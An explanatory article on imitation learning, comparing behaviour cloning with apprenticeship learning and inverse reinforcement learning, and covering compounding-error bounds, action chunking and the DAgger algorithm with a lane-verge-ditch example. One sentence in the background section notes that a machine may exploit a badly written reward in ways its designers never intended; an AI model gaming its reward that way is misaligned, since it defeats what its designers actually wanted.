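# Apprenticeship learning and pure imitation: inferring an expert's goal, and recovering from states the expert never reached

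## Background: learning a task from an expert's demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm, or an existing computer program. The machine gets no score for its attempts and has to work out how to act from the recordings.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that somebody must first define. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to show how hard this can be. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for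 each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither was confident of being able to specify the weights. They report that in practice engineers adjust a reward by hand until the machine behaves as they want. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, add that a machine may exploit a badly written reward in ways its designers never intended, and that trial and error with a real robot can be costly or unsafe.

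### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, the machine picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. For a car, that includes its speed and heading and the nearby traffic as well as its position. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and action. The horizon T is the number of steps in an episode (some papers write H). A discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards, from none at γ = 0 to the same weight as the immediate reward at γ = 1.

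A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average over such trajectories:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ]

In imitation learning, the learner does not see R. Instead, it has a set of trajectories that the expert produced by following a policy π_E. The hidden reward is still the measure of success. The imitation gap is the expert's value minus the learner's, V(π_E) − V(π), with both computed under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng seek a policy whose value is at most a chosen small amount ε below the expert's, whatever the true reward is within the family they allow.

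So the learner cannot compute its own score. In a simulation, an experimenter can compute it by writing a reward and hiding it from the learner, as Abbeel and Ng did in their tests on a grid of cells. On a real road nobody knows the score, so experimenters have to report measures such as distance and speed instead.

The gap also measures only results, not how the learner got them. Two policies that differ only in states neither ever reaches have the same value. The learner can outperform the expert, making the gap negative, because the expert may be imperfect. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

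### What the names mean

Authors use the field's names in overlapping senses. Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" for all learning from an expert, and treat "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" as the umbrella term for two families of methods, and reserve "apprenticeship learning" for the single algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. A claim about apprenticeship learning can therefore refer to the whole field or to that one algorithm, depending on who makes it.

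Imitation learning here means any method of learning a task from demonstrations without being given a reward. The most direct form is behaviour cloning, or pure imitation, in which the learner uses supervised learning to fit a function from recorded states to the expert's actions and never practises the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is good. Apprenticeship learning combines IRL with reinforcement learning. The learner infers candidate rewards from the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert. Behaviour cloning requires a record of the expert's actions, whereas Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning method can work from the sequence of states alone.

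Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, like teaching a network to label photographs, but the learner's actions affect what it sees next. When it is learning to drive, for example, a wrong turn of the wheel changes its view a second later. Its own errors can therefore carry it into situations that the expert's recordings do not contain. Researchers call this difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets covariate shift. Gammelli and colleagues also point out that a human expert and a robot may have different bodies, which can prevent the robot from executing the demonstrated action. The example below leaves out this separate difficulty by giving the expert and learner the same car.

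### A lane, a verge and a ditch

A road has a lane, a grass verge to the right of the lane, and a ditch beyond the verge. At each step the driver steers left, holds straight or steers right. In the lane, steering right puts the car on the verge, and the other two actions keep it in the lane. On the verge, steering left brings the car back to the lane, holding straight keeps it on the grass, and steering right drops it into the ditch. In the ditch, no action has any effect. The true reward is 1 for every step in the lane and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The expert always stays in the lane.

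The expert collects 100 over 100 steps. A learner that strays onto the verge for one step and comes straight back collects 99, an imitation gap of 1. A learner that drives 20 steps in the lane, spends one on the verge and then slides into the ditch collects 20, a gap of 80. Both learners made the same first mistake, and their gaps differ because of a single decision on the verge, where the expert never drove.

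A state is unobserved if it appears in none of the expert's recorded trajectories, which can happen for three different reasons.

Some missing states are ones that the expert would visit but the sample happened to miss. The lane in the example covers a great many states, because bends, rain, low sun and other traffic all vary, and no set of recordings includes every one. If a situation arises in one drive out of a hundred, the chance that it is absent from m independent drives is 0.99ᵐ, which is about 37% for 100 drives and under 1% for 500. More data of the same kind fills such gaps. The learner can often fill them too, by generalizing from similar recorded states that call for much the same action.

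The verge, by contrast, is unobserved because the expert avoids it. Its probability under the expert's policy is zero, so recording more drives would not add it to the demonstrations. But some sequence of actions leads from the verge back to states that the expert does visit, and a learner that finds it loses little.

The expert also avoids the ditch, and a car that enters it cannot get out, whatever the learner knows. Anything that protects the learner from the ditch therefore has to act earlier, while the car is still in the lane or on the verge.

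These three cases look identical in the recordings because each appears only as missing data. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes and then arrives at an intersection the expert never used. The recorded trips may have missed the intersection by chance, or the expert may avoid it because it jams every afternoon. The routes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but what the robot should do depends on it.

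In an unobserved state the learner may lack three kinds of knowledge.

The demonstrations may not include the expert's action in every state the learner reaches. If the expert always stayed in the lane, no recording shows what they would do on the verge, but a policy fitted to those recordings will still output an action there. How bad that action is depends on how the policy extends beyond its data. As an extreme case, one baseline in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has watched the expert and acts at random in every other cell. The grid has 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384, and the learner can start in any of them, so with few demonstrations it spends much of its time acting at random.

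The learner may also not know the reward, and many rewards fit the same behaviour. An expert who considers the verge a slight nuisance and one who considers it as bad as the ditch would both drive flawlessly in the lane. But if a lorry blocked the lane, the first would drive round it on the grass and the second would stop.

Finally, the learner may not know what its actions will do. On wet grass, steering left might bring the car back to the road or start a skid. The learner has this problem even before the car leaves the road, because a trajectory records only the results of actions the expert took. The expert never steers right in the lane, so the learner cannot tell from the data that steering right leads to the verge.

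A learner can have one of these pieces of knowledge without the others. An instructor in the passenger seat can call out the right action when the car is on the roadside verge without explaining what is wrong with being there. An accurate driving simulator shows where each turn of the wheel leads, but not whether the result is good or bad. A learner with the correct reward knows that it should get back to the lane, but may not know how. The main approaches to imitation learning differ largely in which of the three they try to supply and what they assume the learner already has.

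### Where the two approaches came from

The problem with the verge appeared almost as soon as neural networks began to drive. ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. The version that Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1988) learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct curvature for the turn, rather than from a human driver. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a person's driving, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

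Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) reported a remedy. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the computer shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times left and seven times right in steps of 0.25 metres. This produced 14 extra views of the road from up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line. For each view, the program corrected the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement. A long straight stretch could also make the network lose its ability to take bends, so Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes. Each new batch of 15 replaced ten scenes that the network already handled well and five chosen at random. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road not used in training.

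Pomerleau used geometry to calculate the steering labels for the shifted images, since the driver never left the middle of the road and so never showed how to return to it. He could do this because a sideways shift of a road image is easy to fake and everyone agrees on what a car should do when it is a metre off its line. Few tasks have both properties. The van also stayed on the road throughout training, so the network gained no experience of how the van responds to steering on grass.

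The other approach tries to infer the agent's goal. It began in 1998, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its own body. One motive was scientific, since the reward functions of people and animals can't be observed directly. Another was to help a machine learn from a demonstrator. Because Russell's version gives the learner a model of the environment, it assumes the learner already knows the consequences of actions and lacks only the reward function.

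Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and then derived three algorithms. Two require the expert's entire policy, including what the expert would do in states it never reaches. One of these handles a finite table of states, and the other handles large or infinite state spaces by building the reward as a weighted sum of chosen functions. The third algorithm needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all a learner normally has. Because so many rewards fit the same policy, Ng and Russell proposed picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from inferior policies. This choice reduces to linear programming, a standard and efficient form of optimisation.

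Inferring a reward does not by itself produce a policy. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng took the further step of using inferred rewards to train one. They noted that most earlier work on learning from an expert had copied actions directly. An exception was a 1997 experiment by Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal, in which a robot arm received a reward for keeping close to a demonstrated path. That suits a task in which the goal is to follow a particular path. Abbeel and Ng observed that it would not work for highway driving, because the pattern of traffic is different on every drive.

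## The case for copying the expert's actions

Copying actions remained the usual way to learn from demonstrations even after Abbeel and Ng proposed inferring a reward. Its main attraction is that it needs little beyond the recordings. Nobody has to write a reward or build a simulator, the machine cannot crash while it learns, and the expert's work ends with the last recording. Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that avoiding trial and error also tends to make training more stable, and that repeated access to the expert is costly or impossible in many applications.

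Behaviour cloning is used for language models as well as robots and cars. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action.

### The training objective

Suppose the expert has supplied n trajectories of T steps each. The learner chooses a policy from some class Π, for example all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. The simplest objective, the 0-1 loss, is the share of recorded steps on which the policy and the expert disagree:

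L(π) = (1/nT) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[ π(sₜⁱ) ≠ aₜⁱ ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the policy's action in the recorded state differs from the expert's, and 0 otherwise. The log loss depends instead on the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action:

Σᵢ Σₜ log( 1 / π(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ) )

If a policy assigns probability 1 to the expert's action, its loss on that step is 0. The loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at 0.

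Minimising the log loss finds the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they do not affect the comparison, and the learner does not need to know them.

### How errors compound

Both objectives measure the policy only in states that the expert visited. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on how much worse than the expert such a policy can do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates their theorem. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then the policy's total cost over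 T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states the expert would have been in, so the error rates measured on the expert's states still apply. Adding those rates over all T steps shows that the chance that the learner has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the learner may be in a state the expert never reached, where the measured error rates may not hold, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε per step, or at most T²ε over all T steps.

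A harsher version of the road example makes this concrete. Remove the verge, so that the ditch begins at the edge of the lane, and let the learner steer into it with probability ε at each step. The chance that the car is in the ditch by step t is 1 − (1−ε)ᵗ. Summing over the drive gives the expected number of lost steps:

T − (1−ε)(1 − (1−ε)ᵀ)/ε

Over a drive of 100 steps, a learner that never recovers from an error loses about 37 steps on average at ε = 0.01 and about 4.9 at ε = 0.001. If it could repair every error immediately, it would lose only Tε steps on average, which is 1 at the higher error rate and 0.1 at the lower. Without recovery, doubling the drive to 200 steps at ε = 0.001 raises the loss from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as much. The loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the drive's length, although the bound of T²ε is about twice the actual loss when ε is small.

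Ross and colleagues show that the bound improves to uTε if the expert could recover from any single wrong action with a penalty of at most u. This holds only for a learner whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself. Lowering that error rate generally takes more of the expert's time, as the next section explains.

### Counting whole trajectories

The quadratic bound seemed to imply that the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the task length T. By standard statistics, a policy fitted to n trajectories has an error rate of at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. Multiplying by T² gives a loss of at most about T² log(|Π|/δ)/n.

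Foster and colleagues found a better bound. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class Π, and if R is the largest total reward an episode can bring, then the policy that minimises the log loss has an imitation gap of at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound. With 1,000 demonstrations, 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 8.5% of R. With a million candidates, this limit rises only to 14%. If a task gives a single reward of 1, for instance on arrival, R is 1 however long the trip takes, so the bound does not depend on T. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T.

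The proof compares whole trajectories. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. The learner loses at most R if they disagree and nothing otherwise, so the gap is at most Rρ. Both pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting, and it can be estimated from the expert's recordings alone. To bound ρ, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. They show that ρ is at most four times this distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, and that minimising the log loss keeps the distance to at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

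This is consistent with the T²ε theorem, which holds for any policy with error rate ε, however it was trained. The older estimate of how many demonstrations a learner needs combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. The error rate can be as high as log(|Π|/δ)/n when the errors are concentrated, for example on a kind of road that appears in one drive out of n and on which the learner gets every step wrong. The factor T² applies when errors are spread thinly and a single error ruins the rest of a drive, but thinly spread errors occur in many drives. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand, at random, does so in nearly 10% of 100-step drives and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of agreeing with all of 100 recorded drives. To agree with the expert in all n recorded drives, such a policy needs an error rate of roughly 1/(nT) or less. Substituting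 that into T²ε gives T/n, which is linear in T.

For the same reason, the log loss is not essential when the fit is perfect. Foster and colleagues prove that the 0-1 loss gives a similar guarantee if all the policies are deterministic and the learner matches every recorded action. If training leaves some error, however, the 0-1 guarantee again includes a factor of T, while the log-loss guarantee does not.

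### What the guarantee assumes

One assumption, realizability, is that Π contains the expert's exact policy. A network that receives only the current camera image cannot represent the policy of a driver who remembers a cyclist now hidden by a lorry, so the assumption fails for that driver.

The other is parameter sharing, in which the learner uses the same parameters at every time step, as a transformer does when it generates text. The size of the policy class then need not grow with T. In a world with 100 states and two actions, log|Π| is 69 if one policy serves for the whole episode, but 6,931 if the learner fits a separate policy for each of 100 steps. Fitting separate policies puts the factor of T back into the bound. With a reward at every step, growth is then quadratic again, which Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 is unavoidable for a learner with only the recordings. Foster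 and colleagues point out that almost all practical systems share parameters.

The fast rate also requires a deterministic expert. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, as human demonstrators usually do, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With such an expert and rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of demonstrations the learner needs is proportional to T² in the worst case.

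### Whether asking the expert more would help

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound, using a world with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a single mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. For any learning method, even one that knows the dynamics and can query the expert about every state it reaches, some choice of expert and reward makes the expected gap at least a constant times T/n. So without further assumptions about the policy class, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor in general.

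Interaction can still work better for some problems, and Foster and colleagues give several examples. In one, they add a state that the expert never visits, but where the expert's choice of action would reveal which of the two candidate policies is right. Recordings can never include that choice, but a learner that deliberately goes there and asks the expert what to do soon performs as well as the expert.

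The lower bound also counts demonstrations in whole trajectories. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) objects that labelling every state of a trajectory takes a lot of expert effort, and counts labelled states instead. Its method, STAGGER, lets the learner act and asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state from each trajectory. After N such labels, its gap is at most about uT log|Π|/N, while the corresponding bound for cloning from N recorded steps is about RT log|Π|/N. If the total reward R can reach 1,000 and a mistake loses at most u = 10, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as a label takes well under 100 times as much expert effort as a recorded step. On several of four simulated locomotion tasks, each 1,000 steps long, STAGGER matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. The conclusion that interaction does not help therefore depends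 partly on counting whole trajectories rather than labelled states.

### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction about the horizon using neural networks as experts. For each task, they recorded the expert for n episodes of T steps, then trained a second network from random weights with the log loss. The second network had the same architecture as the expert, which ensured realizability. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1 at every horizon.

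In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the network receives the screen image and chooses among nine actions. The experts had learned both tasks by reinforcement learning, and the researchers removed the randomness from their choices. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the gap stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer episodes helped because they contain more examples of the expert's actions. Because the researchers had scaled the rewards, a constant gap means the unscaled loss grew in proportion to the horizon, as the linear bound allows.

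In the language task, a small transformer had to complete strings containing three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order. It earned a reward of 1 only if the whole string was valid. Here, by contrast, the gap grew with the number of symbols it had to add. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, because longer strings require a more complicated policy and hence a larger class Π. As support, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also increased with length. A driving game with obstacles showed the same pattern more weakly. The explanation fits the theory, but weight size is only an indirect measure of how hard a policy is to learn.

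In Walker2d and the driving game, training with squared error worked about as well as training with the log loss, so the good results there do not depend on the choice of loss. They may still depend on the experts, which were all networks that the learner could in principle reproduce exactly, unlike human demonstrators.

### When the class does not contain the expert

Rohatgi, Block, Foster and colleagues (2025) examine what happens without realizability in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They suppose that even the best policy in the class differs from the expert by a squared Hellinger distance of ε², and construct cases in which minimising the log loss selects a policy at a squared distance of order ε²T, however many demonstrations there are. Leaving out constants, a best possible squared distance of 0.001 becomes 0.1 at a horizon of 100. With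 a reward at every step, the guarantee again grows with T². Minimising the log loss can also rule out an otherwise excellent policy, because giving zero probability to just one action that the expert took makes the loss infinite.

The recordings contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a statistical method called the ρ-estimator finds a policy within a constant factor of the best, but it requires a minimax optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also modify the log loss so that the distance grows by a factor of only about T in every case, and prove that no objective that adds up losses step by step, including those used by interactive methods, can guarantee a smaller order of growth. For a simplified kind of language model, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can avoid growth with T. Errors therefore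 need not compound in principle, but any practical learner whose model cannot represent the expert is at risk of it.

### Actions on a continuous scale

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues also requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly almost all the time. This is possible when the actions are button presses or words. But two deterministic drivers whose steering angles always differ by a hundredth of a degree never take the same action, so the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectories is 2, the maximum. The bound on the gap is then 8R, which is too large to guarantee anything.

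Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the difficulty is real and not just a flaw in the proof. They consider stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, and a smooth, deterministic expert. Even then, on some problems, every smooth, deterministic learner's error in operation exceeds the error achievable on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result covers any method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice.

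In the proof, the learner faces two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert, and has too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe, since both worlds are stable without intervention, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the expert's states makes one of the two worlds unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this problem, so the learner fails because it doesn't know what its own actions will do.

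In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning with squared error drifted further and further off. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, and cloning did not get worse on Walker2d as the horizon grew, although Walker2d also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the neighbouring states and the expert's policy keeps the system stable. But they also show that if the system is unstable without the expert's control, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

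A common way to apply the log loss to continuous actions is to round them. If a program divides a steering range of 60 degrees into 60 bins, the learner only has to choose a bin, but rounding introduces an error of up to half a degree that more data cannot remove. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the performance lost to rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy gives nearly the same action probabilities in neighbouring states. They also find that a rounding scheme learned from data can have a tiny average error on the expert's actions and still break the second condition, which can lead to large losses. Fixed bins are less likely to break it.

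### Predicting several actions at once

Robot engineers had meanwhile adopted action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from a single observation and the robot carries out some or all of them before observing again. This improves results so consistently that almost every large robot-learning project since 2023 has used it, even though it seems risky.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. A policy that reacts at every step also reacts to its own errors and may amplify them. During a chunk it cannot react, and a stable system damps the disturbance by itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, regardless of the horizon. The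 required chunk length grows only logarithmically with constants describing the system. The robot must carry out the chunk, because a policy that predicts many actions but uses only the first is still subject to the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller already steers the hand to whatever position the policy outputs.

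Where the system is unstable, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the machine on some runs, while recording the commands the expert intended. The expert then has to correct small deviations, and the corrections enter the data. The other runs stay free of noise, because the noisy ones drift away from the path the learner should follow. This method needs only one round of recording, but the learner no longer relies on the expert's normal behaviour alone, much as when Pomerleau shifted his camera images.

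Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested how much of the benefit comes from committing to a sequence of actions. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. In their theoretical model, an error in the state can carry over in full to the next state and also cause an equally large error in the action, so it can double at each step. An ordinary policy can therefore lose up to the order of 2ᵀε. Both chunking and delay reduce this to (k+1)^(T/k)·ε. At k = 10, the error then grows by at most about 27% per step instead of 100%. Over 100 steps that is still a factor of 26 billion, which is useless as a guarantee, but the shared bound indicates that the benefit comes from using older observations. These predate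 the latest errors, so they are closer to what the expert saw. With either technique, a car that has just strayed onto the verge would still be steering by its earlier view of the lane, but it would not have learned what to do on the verge.

The researchers trained policies on human demonstrations from two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length or delay in each case.

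| Tasks | Current observation, one action | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Libero, a fixed delay does about as well as chunking or better, partly because the human demonstrators pause. When opening a drawer, they stopped briefly at the handle before pulling. The current image doesn't show how long a pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only that image predicts a mixture of waiting and moving. On Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues predicted the human's action best from an observation ten steps old. But old observations did not help prediction most on the tasks where chunking helped success most, so pauses explain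 only part of the gain.

On Robomimic, a fixed delay performs worse than chunking, but choosing the delay at random at each step closes most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues infer that a chunking policy works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because it has learned to predict each action from observations of many ages. Training several chunking networks separately and combining them performs better still, most clearly on Transport. In three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations of each, random delay again matched or outperformed chunking.

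All these tests ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people revise their movements far less often than that, so successive recorded actions belong to a single decision and the robot does better when it carries them out together.

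## The case for asking the expert to correct the learner

Action chunking and delay do not settle what the learner should do once it is on the roadside verge. The direct remedy is to let the learner drive, see where it ends up, and ask the expert what to do there. In 2011 Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which is still the usual reference point for interactive methods.

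Where cloning minimises disagreement with the expert on the expert's states, DAgger aims to minimise it on the learner's own:

minimise over π in Π: E_{s∼d_π}[ ℓ(s, π) ]

Here d_π is the distribution of states over an episode when π is in control, and ℓ is a loss such as the 0-1 loss. The problem is difficult because π appears twice, so a change that improves the policy on one set of states also changes which states it reaches. An earlier method, forward training, avoided this by training a separate policy for each time step in order, each on the states reached by following the previous policies. A task of 1,000 steps then needs 1,000 policies, and the learner cannot finish an episode until the last one is trained. DAgger trains a single policy and can stop after any round.

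### DAgger line by line

The algorithm needs a policy class Π, a supervised learning method, and an expert who can name the right action in any state.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, run the policy πᵢ = βᵢπ_E + (1−βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert's action goes to the machine with probability βᵢ, and the learner's action otherwise. Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration. In the simplest version β is 0 from then on, and the learner has full control.
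3. For every state in the resulting trajectories, record the action the expert would have taken, even if the machine did something else.
4. Add these pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
5. Fit the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, to the whole of D, then return to line 2.
6. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best on validation data.

In the road example, the first round yields only states in the lane. In the second round, the learner drives alone, turns right by mistake, holds straight on the grass for a few steps and slides into the ditch. The expert marks the turn as wrong and answers "steer left" for every state on the grass. The expert's answers for the ditch are useless because no action has any effect there. The policy is then retrained with examples of a recovery that the expert never performed.

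Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting the lane as it learns the verge. It is also the basis of the guarantee. Fitting all the data so far is a no-regret strategy for suitable losses, so its average loss over many rounds approaches ε_N, the average loss of the single policy that is best for all the rounds together. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly T rounds, with enough data in each, at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T on its own states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical machines, stresses that this bound depends on the loss the learner can achieve in the states it visits. If no policy in Π can handle both the lane and the verge, ε_N stays high however long the training lasts.

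### What one mistake costs

A low error rate does not yet mean a small loss of reward, because some errors cost more than others. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s at step t and then letting the expert finish the episode. The recoverability u is the smallest number for which

Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, π_E(s)) ≤ u

for every step t, every action a and every state s that the learner can reach at that step. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

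The bound follows from replacing the learner by the expert one step at a time. Let π_{1:t} be the policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert from then on. Then π_{1:T} is the learner and π_{1:0} is the expert. Writing J for a policy's expected total cost, the difference between them is a sum of T small changes:

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σₜ [ J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1}) ]

Both policies in each bracket follow the learner up to step t, so they have the same distribution of states at that step. One then takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's, and both follow the expert afterwards. Each bracket therefore equals the average of Q_t(s, π(s)) − Q_t(s, π_E(s)) over the states the learner reaches at step t. This difference is zero where the learner and expert agree and at most u where they disagree. If they disagree with probability ε, averaged over the learner's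 states, the sum is at most uTε.

Unlike in the T²ε bound for cloning, a wrong action on the verge counts towards ε here like any other error.

If a fence separates the verge from the ditch, steering right on the grass just keeps the car there. A wrong turn in the lane then puts the car on the grass for one step, and a wrong action on the grass keeps it there for one more. So u = 1, and a learner with an error rate of 1% loses at most one step in 100 on average. Without the fence, a car that is on the verge at step 2 of a 100-step drive and steers right into the ditch loses the remaining 98 steps, which the expert would have spent in the lane. With u = 98, the bound is 98 steps, barely better than the 100 that T²ε gives for the same error rate. In general, u stays constant as T grows if the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, and it grows in proportion to T if a mistake can be permanent.

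The bound can be far too pessimistic because u reflects the worst possible mistake, however rare. The sum in the proof weights each mistake by the harm it does. If a learner often clips the grass but never turns towards the ditch, each clip adds 1 to the sum, whatever the value of u.

### Two video games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with learners that were simple even in 2011. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image set the steering five times a second, and a person with a joystick supplied the labels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off, and the game then puts it back in the middle. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With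 SMILe, an older interactive method that switches at random between the policies from all its rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 labelled moments each, Mario covered 2,980 units on average if the learner had full control from the second round, and 3,030 if the expert's share of control halved each round. Cloning stopped improving at a much shorter distance because Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some way off, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed against one. Ross and colleagues suggest that sharing control helped slightly because the expert could free Mario when he got stuck in the early rounds, so fewer of the recorded moments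 showed the same spot.

Both games were well suited to asking the expert for corrections. Tux Kart immediately undid every fall, so no mistake was permanent, and the expert in Mario answered 100,000 questions without tiring. A person answering at the same rate of five per second would need more than five and a half hours.

### The burden on the expert

Several methods reduce the number of questions the expert has to answer. *Physical AI* describes robots that ask for help only when their estimates cross a threshold, which saves the expert's time only to the extent that those estimates are accurate. Li and Zhang's STAGGER uses one expert label per trajectory, and they also propose a version that starts from existing recordings. It discards every policy that contradicts a recorded step, then uses the expert's answers to choose among the rest. They prove that this version does not do much worse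 than using either source of data alone, and they construct a problem on which it needs less of the expert's effort than either.

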